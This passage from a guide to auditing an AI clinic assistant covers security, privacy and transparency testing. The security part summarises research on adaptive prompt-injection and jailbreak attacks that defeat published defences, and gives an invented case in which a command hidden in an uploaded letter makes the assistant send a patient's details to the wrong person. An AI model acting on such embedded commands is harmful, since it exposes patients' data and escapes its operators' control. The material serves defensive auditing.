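The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of succeeding. A result of "below 1%" therefore allows a success rate at which a patient attacker would probably get through in an afternoon. A single success in 300 attempts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

NIST found that repeating attacks may give more realistic results when testing whether AI agents can be hijacked. Repetition raised the attacks' average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

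The same formula applies to accidental disclosures. Even if 30,000 ordinary test conversations produce none, there could still be up to four a day in real use.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble the attacks the tool will face. Trying 300 rewordings of one trick is closer to making a single attempt than 300. Real attackers also read the assistant's replies, drop what fails and build on what nearly worked, so their success rate can be far above the one the auditor measured.

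### Fixed tests against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the difference can be by testing 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). For most of these defences, the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers attacked each defence with methods adapted to it. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

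Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences make the user's real request more prominent, either by marking trusted text or by repeating the request. On a fixed set of attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. Adaptive search raised them above 95%.
- One defence trains the model to resist injections. Its success rate for attackers went from 2% on the fixed set to 96%.
- Of four filters that scan for malicious text, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the best let through 71%.
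- One defence runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when it knew how the defence worked.

On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every case. An auditor who runs only an automated tool will therefore miss some attacks that people can find.

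These attackers had large computing budgets and, when attacking filters, could see each filter's confidence scores. A criminal targeting a group of clinics may have neither advantage. The researchers accept that filters are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences try to make the model resist an attack or to detect one, so the study provides little evidence about assistants that lack the permissions needed to do harm.

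Another competition used complete agent tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The number of harmful actions that someone managed to trigger is more useful to a clinic than the average success rate, because many of the attempts were poor.

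The study also shows how a fixed test set can mislead. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. The researchers published 95 of the Qwen attacks, none of which had worked on any closed model (one whose files the developer keeps secret). An auditor who ran this published set against an assistant built on one of those closed models could expect a perfect score and would learn almost nothing about the assistant's security.

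The competition's rates do not predict those of real attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, which made their task easier than a criminal's. But they had only one turn, whereas someone chatting with the clinic assistant can build up to an attack over several messages. Staff of some of the companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

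The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more robust. In the replay, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the replay used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people trying to break it.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result on the limits of formal proof, to show that no fixed set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. Vassilev's employer, NIST (2026), presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updates. The proof doesn't show how much effort a successful attack takes, and a tool that takes a skilled team three months to break is much safer than one that takes a novice an hour. An auditor can estimate that effort but should never certify that a tool is immune to prompt injection.

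Fixed sets of attacks are still useful because they take little effort to run. An auditor can use them to check whether a tool has fallen behind known attacks and to compare two releases. The audit report should give their results separately from those of adaptive testing and state how much time the testers had, what they knew about the defences and whether they were people or programs.

### Grading findings and retesting fixes

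The auditor grades each finding by the harm it could do and by what an attacker would need. An attack that works once in 200 tries but can open any patient's record is more serious than one that makes the assistant swear every time. The grade can be lower if the attacker needs an employee's password than if a stranger could do the same thing from the public chat. A fault that exposes patients' data or lets the assistant act without authority would normally be a major nonconformity.

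An average attack success rate is a poor basis for a grade because it is easy to lower by adding attacks that fail. If five of 100 adaptive attacks succeed, the rate is 5%. Adding 900 old attacks that all fail lowers it to 0.5%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

A person should also confirm the important results. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders are AI models too, and attacks can fool them.

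To check a fix, an auditor needs to repeat the original attack many times, because an attack that worked once can later fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time, one failure after a fix could easily be luck, but five in a row would have only a 3% chance of happening if the fix had changed nothing. For an attack that works 4% of the time, the auditor needs about 75 failures in a row to reach similar confidence.

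The testers should then try to get around the fix, because the provider may have blocked one wording without correcting the underlying fault. They should also check that real patients can still use the assistant. A filter that rejects every letter containing the word "send" would stop some attacks, but it would also block many ordinary letters.

### A worked example: the clinic assistant

The auditor chooses tests that match the harms the clinics fear most, and spends only half a day on model theft. These are the invented results for release 4.2:

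| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 30,000 conversations modelled on ordinary patients | No disclosures |
| 3,000 known attacks, placed in messages and documents | None succeeded |
| 15 working days of adaptive attacks by two people with automated tools | One successful route, found on the sixth day |
| 20 direct calls to the message function, each naming the wrong patient | The software sent all 20 messages |
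| Comparison of 14 former employees with active accounts | One could still open a test server |
| False statement placed in a test copy of the help pages | Nobody noticed for nine days |

On the sixth day, a tester hid a command in an insurance letter that made the assistant send one invented patient's appointment details to another. The attack succeeded in 46 of 200 repeats (23%). At that rate, an attacker who uploaded ten such letters would have a 93% chance of at least one success. Tests with 3,000 known attacks had supported a success rate below 0.1%, but only for attacks of the same kinds.

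The direct calls showed that the cause was the message function, which accepted any recipient the model named. Anyone who could influence the model could therefore choose who received a message. The auditor records this as a major nonconformity. The open account is a minor one because the test server held no patient data. The problem with the help pages is also minor because a false statement there could mislead patients about a bill but not expose their records.

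The provider first adds a filter that detects the letter. The original letter then fails all 200 times, but a tester gets a reworded version through the same afternoon. The second fix, in release 4.2.1, stops the model from choosing the recipient. The software now sends messages only to the logged-in patient. This fix is much easier to check because the auditor can read the few lines of code that enforce it.

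The auditor could defend a finding like this:

From 10 to 28 May 2027, two testers who knew the assistant's instructions and defences attacked release 4.2 with the model version dated 15 November 2026. A command hidden in an uploaded document made the assistant send one invented patient's appointment details to another in 46 of 200 attempts. Release 4.2 therefore does not meet criterion 2 (major nonconformity). The cause was a message function that accepted any recipient the model named. In release 4.2.1, the software allows messages only to the patient who has logged in. The auditor reviewed this code and made 20 direct calls that named other patients, all of which the software refused. Three more days of attacks in June did not get around this restriction. The auditor considers this fault corrected but does not conclude that release 4.2.1 meets criterion 2, which requires 15 days of attacks.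 None of 3,000 known attacks succeeded against release 4.2, but this does not show how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The auditor did not test the model developer's internal systems.

The clinics can then pay for the remaining 12 days of attacks, or use release 4.2.1 with document uploads switched off until the auditor finishes.

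## Auditing privacy and data protection

Most of a privacy audit of the clinic assistant concerns databases, contracts and documents. The auditor does this work before testing the language model because it shows which patient data the model could have learned.

Some of the best evidence on what goes wrong comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports the results of audits of companies that sell AI tools for finding and screening job applicants. Much like the assistant's provider, those companies handled personal data for other organisations and had a commercial interest in using it to improve their products.

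### Following one conversation

The auditor starts with the provider's data map, which should list what data the provider collects, where each copy goes, who can read it and when the provider deletes it. The auditor then checks the map by experiment. Writing as one of the 500 invented patients, the auditor puts an odd phrase, such as "violet accordion", into a question about a bill and searches for it in:

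- the provider's conversation database
- the request that went to the model developer, including any patient data that the software added
- the cloud company's backups
- error reports and usage statistics
- support tickets, emails and spreadsheets into which staff have copied parts of the logs

The auditor should also crash the assistant on a test server, because an error-reporting tool can send the whole conversation to another company. The auditor can't inspect the model developer's servers, so the report lists them as taken on trust. A copy of the data that isn't on the map is a problem even if it is well protected, because the provider can't delete data it has forgotten about.

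For each item of data, the auditor asks what would stop working without it. The assistant needs a phone number to send a reminder, but it doesn't need a diagnosis to move an appointment. One recruitment company that the ICO praised collected no more than ten years of each applicant's job history.

### Legal basis and purpose

In EU and UK data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. A controller needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent or a contract, and must meet an extra condition for sensitive data such as health records. For booking and billing, the clinics are the controllers and the provider is their processor.

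This changes if the provider reuses the conversations for its own purposes. Most of the companies the ICO audited had reused applicants' data to train, test or maintain their tools, and many couldn't show that this was compatible with the original purpose. Several wrongly called themselves processors. The ICO treats a company as a controller if it uses several customers' data to develop one shared model. If the provider did this with patients' conversations, it would need its own legal basis, and would have to meet a condition for using health data and tell patients. Replacing names with codes wouldn't remove these duties, because the law still treats coded data as personal.

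Companies often claim "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for using personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, sets three conditions: the interest must be lawful, specific and real; the company must need the data to pursue it; and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. Developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, but the provider doesn't need real conversations if invented ones would train the chatbot just as well.

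To find undisclosed data reuse, the auditor asks for a list of every program and staff account that read the conversation database in the past six months, then finds out what each did with the data.

The stated purpose also has to be narrow enough to check. The ICO has warned that companies may define the purposes of AI agents too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, according to *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, a summary by SCL, a UK technology law society. An auditor can compare the logs with a purpose such as "booking, moving and cancelling appointments and explaining bills", whereas "helping patients" would cover almost anything the assistant could do.

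### The impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment describes a planned use of personal data, the risks to people and the safeguards against them. The auditor traces the data first, then reads the assessment to compare it with what really happens.

The ICO found that many assessments had no detailed map of data flows and didn't consider ways to use less data. Some companies had written theirs just before the audit. One company had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. It had not finished answering some questions, and it listed risks to the company rather than to applicants.

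The auditor can check an assessment's edit history to see when the company wrote it, then pick three of the promised safeguards and ask to see each one working. If the clinics promised in their assessment that the assistant never sends diagnoses to the model developer, the auditor can quickly test that promise by checking the request that contained "violet accordion".

### Retention and suppliers

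One company in the ICO's audits told people that it kept their profiles for a year. But it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. The provider could make the same mistake with its 30-day limit. If every new message restarted the count, the provider would never delete the conversation of a patient who wrote every three weeks.

The auditor therefore looks up the oldest conversation everywhere the provider stores conversations, and searches for the planted phrase again on day 31. Backups need a separate check because restoring one can bring back deleted conversations. The auditor asks engineers to restore an old backup on a test server and sees whether the software removes the expired conversations again.

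To check suppliers, the auditor compares the provider's list of subcontractors with its invoices for software and cloud services. The provider has to explain why any company it pays to handle data is missing from the list. Each contract should state what data the supplier receives, for what purpose and for how long, and whether the supplier may train models on it. The auditor can't learn these terms from a supplier's privacy seal. The ICO found contracts so vague that employers didn't know what happened to applicants' data.

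### Correction and erasure

People in the EU and the UK can ask an organisation to correct their data and, in many cases, to erase it. The auditor tests this with two invented patients. One asks the organisation to update their phone number, and the auditor then triggers a reminder to see which number the assistant uses. The other asks it to erase all their conversations. The organisation normally has one month to respond, after which the auditor repeats the search for planted phrases. Clinics usually have to keep medical records for years and can refuse to erase them, but this doesn't entitle the provider to keep the chat.

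Data is much harder to erase once a model has learned from it. In an ICO consultation, developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining a model to remove someone's data would be impractical or impossible. They proposed filtering the model's output instead, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. The ICO replied that a filter doesn't delete anything from the model, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*. A filter can still keep ordinary questions from revealing patients' data, but it can't stop someone who obtains the model without the filter. The clinics' best protection is to keep patients' data out of training.

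### Three places where the assistant could hold patient data

If the assistant reveals a diagnosis, it could have got it from any of three places, and each needs a different check:

| Place | How the data gets there | Main check | What a clean result can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Training data** | A company trains a model on patients' conversations | Contracts and account settings, then extraction and membership tests | Data that the model has learned but the tests didn't bring out |
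| **Stored conversations** | The provider and its suppliers keep logs and backups | Search for planted phrases before and after the deletion date | Copies in systems that nobody listed |
| **Documents it looks up** | The software fetches a patient's file and adds it to the model's input | Compare the fields fetched with the fields needed; ask for other patients' data | Rare mix-ups between patients |

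To narrow down where the assistant got the diagnosis, the auditor sends the same question directly to the language model, through an account with no access to patient records or past conversations. If the model can't answer, the assistant probably looked it up, and the provider can fix the rule that decides which files the software fetches. If the model can answer, it may have learned the diagnosis in training, which the provider can't undo.

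The auditor can also plant a record among the documents that the assistant looks up. The auditor asks the same questions many times with the record present and many times without it, then tests whether the replies reveal if it was there. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes audits of this type for examples placed in a model's input.

### Extracting training data

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training can make a particular passage so probable that the model reproduces it. Researchers call this "memorisation", and they use "extraction" for recovering the passage from the model.

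The standard extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Requiring an exact match is too strict for patient data, because a model that changes one word of a medical letter can still disclose the diagnosis. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) presents a method that also covers near matches.

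The test can also find memorisation where there is none. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT exactly reproduced both a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data and some original prose that wasn't. The researchers therefore recommend comparing the results with those for similar text that the model has never seen. If a model completes 8% of the appointment letters in its training data and 8% of new ones, it may have learned only the usual wording of such letters.

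The clinics' auditor can avoid this problem with random numbers. During the audit, each of the 500 invented patients mentions a different six-digit reference number to the assistant. When the developer releases its next model, the auditor gives it the start of each patient's sentence and asks for the number. A model not trained on the numbers would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing each, and about a 0.05% chance of guessing at least one of the 500. Even one correct answer would be strong evidence that the developer had broken its signed promise not to train on patients' text.

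If the model gets none right, that is only weak evidence that the developer kept its promise. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, with repeated text at greater risk. At 0.1%, a developer that had trained on all 500 conversations would still have about a 60% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of passing the test. A safety filter can also hide memorised text. Attackers used simple, repetitive prompts to get earlier versions of ChatGPT to release training text.

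### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be harmful even if the model never repeats the record. If a company trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, knowing that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces membership inference to Shokri and colleagues. They trained imitations of the target model, some with the record being tested and some without, and learned how the outputs differed. They then looked for the same difference in the target model's outputs. Other tests measure the probability the model assigns to a text, since models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the test classifies the text as training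 data.

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags as training data, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags. If the true-positive rate is 30%, the false-positive rate is 5%, and 100 of the 10,000 patients tested were in the training data, the test correctly flags 30 patients and wrongly flags 495. Only about 6% of the flagged patients were in the training data, so a flag alone wouldn't justify the auditor telling a patient that the developer had used their record.

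Such tests work poorly on large language models, which train on huge amounts of text and process most of it only a few times. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so they knew which texts had been used in training. The best tests reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning a 68% chance of scoring a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, where guessing would give 50%. Curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than other types, so an auditor who cares about medical conversations should measure how well a test works on those.

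Some earlier results looked better because the benchmarks were flawed. A typical benchmark treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's training as members and later articles as non-members. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), a program that only counted words could separate the two groups almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks of this kind, without consulting the model. The program had detected a difference between two sets of text, which is no evidence of what the model had learned. An auditor who compared January's conversations with June's could make the same mistake by detecting seasonal differences, such as more mentions of flu.

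*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models whose developers published copies saved partway through training. Text used in training just before a copy was saved is a member for that copy, and text used just after is a non-member, but both come from the same source. This matched design is safer for an audit because a positive result has fewer explanations other than training on the text, although critics object that benchmarks that remove such differences depart from the standard form of the test. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

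A record that is easy to detect by membership inference isn't necessarily easy to extract, so a good result on one test doesn't remove the need for the other.

### Differential privacy and what an audit can prove

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what a model reveals about any one record in its training data. The developer typically adds random noise during training, so that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that record. Two numbers describe the guarantee. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

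Take two sets of training data that differ only in one patient's record. For any outcome *A*, the guarantee requires:

P(*A* with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(*A* without the record) + δ

The auditor can choose any outcome, so let *A* be "the membership test answers yes". Its probability with the record is the true-positive rate, and its probability without the record is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

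true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Solving for ε gives:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

With a true-positive rate of 30%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a negligible δ, ε is at least ln(0.30 / 0.05) = ln 6, or about 1.8. An actual true-positive rate of 30% would therefore disprove a developer's claim that ε was 1, because the rate could then be at most e × 5%, or about 14%.

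*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a similar bound from the test's "no" answers. In this example, it is ln(0.95 / 0.70), or about 0.3. The auditor uses the larger of the two bounds.

In practice, the auditor only has estimates of these rates. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A coin toss decides whether a planted record goes into the training data, the auditor trains a model, and the test guesses which way the coin fell. After many rounds, the auditor has an estimate of each rate, but luck may have made the test look better than it is. A cautious auditor therefore uses the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. Auditors usually calculate these with the Clopper–Pearson method, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes. If the measured rates are 30% and 5%, the auditor can claim the following with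 95% confidence:

| Rounds with the record, and again without it | Lowest plausible true-positive rate | Highest plausible false-positive rate | ε is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12% | 25% | 0 |
| 200 | 24% | 9% | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 28% | 6% | 1.5 |

The auditor can't claim anything about ε with only 20 rounds of each kind. With 200, the lower bound on ε is just under 1, so the auditor still can't disprove a claim that ε is 1. An auditor who tries several tests and reports the best one has to allow for a greater chance that the result was due to luck.

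*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of rounds also limits what a perfect test can show. If the test guessed right in all 400 rounds, the auditor could conclude only that ε was at least about 4, so an audit of this size could never disprove a claim that ε was 8.

If an attack fails to detect whether a record was in the training data, that is only weak evidence that the model protects privacy. When the test is positive equally often with and without the record, the lower bound on the privacy parameter ε is ln 1 = 0, which rules nothing out because ε is never negative. A poor enough test would give the same result for a model that had memorised every patient's file. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines such an audit as one that produces a lower bound on ε. The audit can show that a developer's privacy claim is false, but not that it is true.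 To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a mathematical proof of the training method's privacy guarantee and a check that the code follows the method.

Training a large language model 400 times is too expensive, so newer methods use a single training run and randomly include or exclude each of many planted records. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs no retraining. It checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to each identifier that already occurs in the training data than to made-up alternatives. The auditor still needs to know what was in the training data, which the clinics' auditor does not know. The bound would become useful if the provider trained a small model of its own on patients' messages and advertised a value of ε.

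### When a model itself counts as personal data

If a model contains personal data, data protection law applies to the model as well as to its training data. The EDPB concluded in its opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. This must hold for every person in the training data, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

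The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It allows regulators to expect tougher testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. A developer can support its case with records of how it chose and filtered its data, its use of techniques such as differential privacy, and reports of who tested the model against attacks, when and how. But the EDPB treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. An auditor should therefore list the attacks the model resisted, without calling the model anonymous.

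The opinion also affects companies that use someone else's model. If the model contains personal data, the clinics should check that the developer didn't obtain or use that data unlawfully. The check should be more detailed when the risk to patients is higher. They could ask where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. Even if the model were anonymous, the law would still cover everything patients wrote to the assistant.

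### What regulators' own audits have found

The ICO's recruitment audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024. Its staff read policies and design documents and interviewed employees. Some companies had combined information from millions of people's online profiles, and others had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names, often without a legal basis. The companies fully accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations and partly accepted the rest.

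The companies had agreed to these audits, so the results may not be typical. The ICO later checked the progress of only some of the companies. The audits also left out generative AI, so they provide no evidence about what language models memorise.

The ICO then gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its *Recruitment rewired*. It found that many were probably letting software make decisions about applicants without meaningful human involvement, and with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had meanwhile made such decisions easier to automate, as the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) explains. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO describes the work as "not an audit or investigation". It had nevertheless ordered some employers to change their practices, and 16 companies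 had acted on its recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

The ICO has also examined the companies that train the largest models. In 2025 it chose 11 developers, partly for their UK market share and their use of riskier training data. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The eleventh, xAI, is under formal investigation. According to Stan, the ICO also acknowledged that the way developers now train their models makes the UK's data protection rules difficult to follow. The clinics should therefore be cautious if their model's developer simply assures them that its training was lawful.

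*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, give people ways to exercise their rights, and show evidence that safeguards materially reduce the risk. The ICO is also concerned about growing evidence that people can extract training data, which may include passwords. It asked for evidence on AI agents by 20 November 2026 and will use the replies in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Until the code appears, the clinics and their auditor have to write detailed criteria for the assistant themselves.

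## Checking transparency

In a transparency audit, the auditor checks what the provider has told people about the clinic assistant and whether it is true. Much of the evidence comes from the security and privacy tests, which show what the assistant does.

### What patients, clinics and regulators need

A patient needs to see at a glance that a machine is answering. A clinic needs detailed documentation before it signs a contract, and a regulator investigating a complaint needs records from the day of the incident. If a provider writes one long policy for all three, it may not meet any of these needs well.

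| Audience | What they should receive | A typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Patients** | Notice that they are dealing with AI and which clinic it acts for; what happens to the text they write; how to reach a person or correct a mistake | The notice appears only in the terms of use |
| **Clinics** | Intended uses and known faults; the model version; test results and methods; a list of suppliers; what the assistant can do without approval; warning of changes | The test results come from an older release |
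| **Regulators** | Technical documentation, change records, logs and test reports; the provider's reasons for its legal classification | Staff wrote the records after the regulator asked for them |

The auditor also checks that these versions agree. If the provider tells patients that it keeps their conversations for 30 days, but its contract with the clinics allows 90, either the patients or the clinics have the wrong information.

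### The EU's disclosure duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider to tell patients in the EU that they are dealing with AI, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, and must tell people when using AI to recognise their emotions. The clinics would have this last duty if they added a phone line that judged callers' moods from their voices.

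The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are specific enough for an auditor to test. If the clinics are in the EU, the auditor can make five checks:

- **Opening notice.** The auditor opens the assistant on a phone, on a computer and with a screen reader, in English and Spanish, and by every route a patient might take. The notice must appear by the first exchange. A line in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a statement that the system "uses LLMs". A greeting such as "Hello, I'm your clinic assistant" would therefore fail.
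- **Direct questions.** The assistant must disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. The auditor asks in 300 different ways whether a person is answering.
- **Reminders.** One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including conversations about insurance, complaints and health advice, or with elderly people. The clinic assistant explains insurance to patients of all ages. The audit's fifth criterion covers only the start of a conversation, so the assistant could meet it and still fall short of the guidelines.
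- **Outgoing messages.** An AI agent should disclose both that it is AI and whom it acts for. The auditor reads the reminders that the assistant writes and sends to patients as well as its replies in the chat.
- **Machine-readable marks.** The auditor runs the provider's detection tool on 200 messages from the assistant and 200 from clinic staff, and counts the errors of each kind. A second run, after copying the text into an email, shows whether the mark survives ordinary use. If the provider relies on a legal exception to marking, the auditor asks for its reasoning.

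Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that their marks and labels comply. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed the code to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and the auditor can ask to see that comparison. The code doesn't cover the opening notice, so providers choose their own method for that.

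The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. An auditor should therefore report a departure from the guidelines as a legal risk, not a proven breach. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a provider with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

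### What the model's developer has to document

The assistant's provider can explain the rented model to the clinics only as well as the developer has explained it to the provider. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to:

- keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits
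- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The AI Office has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that little of the information developers must supply has to be public. The auditor can't demand the AI Office's file, but the tool's provider is entitled to the information meant for companies that build on the model. The auditor asks for the provider's copy, checks that it covers the model version in use, and looks for any warning that the provider has ignored.

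The training-data summary follows an official template, which includes a question about whether the developer trained on its users' conversations. If the developer answers "yes", the auditor should ask which customers' text it used. The answer might refer only to people who use a free chatbot, so it wouldn't prove that the developer had broken its promise about patients' text.

Some developers point to their signature on the EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is a useful guide to compliance, but only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a developer complies. The Commission had not requested any such standards for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. An auditor should treat the signature as a promise and look for evidence that the developer has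 kept it.

### Testing whether a document is true

An auditor who only collects documents can show that they exist. To find out whether they are true, the auditor works through these steps:

1. **Split the document into claims.** Nobody can check "we take privacy seriously". An auditor can check "we share patients' data with two suppliers".
2. **Look for evidence that somebody created for another purpose.** The supplier invoices from the privacy audit are a good example, because the accounts staff had no reason to make them match the privacy notice.
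3. **Compare several sources.** The configuration shows how the assistant is set up today, but an engineer may have changed it yesterday, so the auditor also checks last month's logs and the suppliers' contracts.
4. **Repeat the published tests.** The auditor needs the same model version, questions, settings and marking rules. The auditor then tries new questions of the same kind. If the assistant gets 95% of the published questions right but only 80% of the new ones, the model may have seen the published ones in training.
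5. **Try the notices on people.** The auditor asks 40 patients to book an appointment and then asks them who or what answered, and what happens to the text they wrote. If 36 of them know that it was a machine, the share among all similar patients is probably between 76% and 97%. The group should include older people, Spanish speakers and people who use screen readers.

Published material is rarely enough to repeat a developer's tests. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues examined, only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and questions for their capability tests. None had disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. The auditor usually has to ask for this material, and should mark a result "not verified" if the developer refuses.

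### What the transparency indexes measure

Two public indexes track how much AI companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that develop large models for others to build on. Its latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

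Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, where they met 15% of the indicators on average. They met 25% of the indicators on how people use their models, 26% of those on computing power and 69% of those on their rules for acceptable use. Some gaps would matter to the clinics. Six companies didn't disclose how they number and retire model versions, and several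 privacy policies didn't explain whether a deletion request also removes a person's data from the training data.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. But the 2025 edition used 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made some of the others stricter and covered a different set of companies, so the averages are not directly comparable. Seven of the nine companies that were scored in both 2024 and 2025 got lower scores in 2025. The best evidence of a real decline is that companies withheld information about newer models that they had published about earlier ones. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither disclosed this information in 2025.

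*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents, which are finished tools that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and corrections from the companies, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved.

The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety (56%), and only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model. Most agents did not disclose by default that they were AI, which Article 50 now requires of many of them in the EU. A blog summary, *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), adds that 23 of the 30 agents showed no evidence of independent testing. Some companies may have paid for tests and kept the results private. The researchers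 had changed their selection rules and questions since the first edition in 2024, so the figures don't show a trend, although both editions found little public information on safety. The index leaves out specialised tools, so the clinics wouldn't find their assistant in it.

Neither index measures whether disclosures are accurate. IBM, for example, published a score of 0.81 for how well one of its models avoids leaking personal information. The transparency index gives IBM credit for publishing such results, but the index's researchers did not repeat the test or judge whether 0.81 is good enough. A company can also earn a point by stating that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the supplier that does. In principle, a company that published 100 detailed falsehoods could score 100 and outrank an honest company that answered only 40 of the questions.

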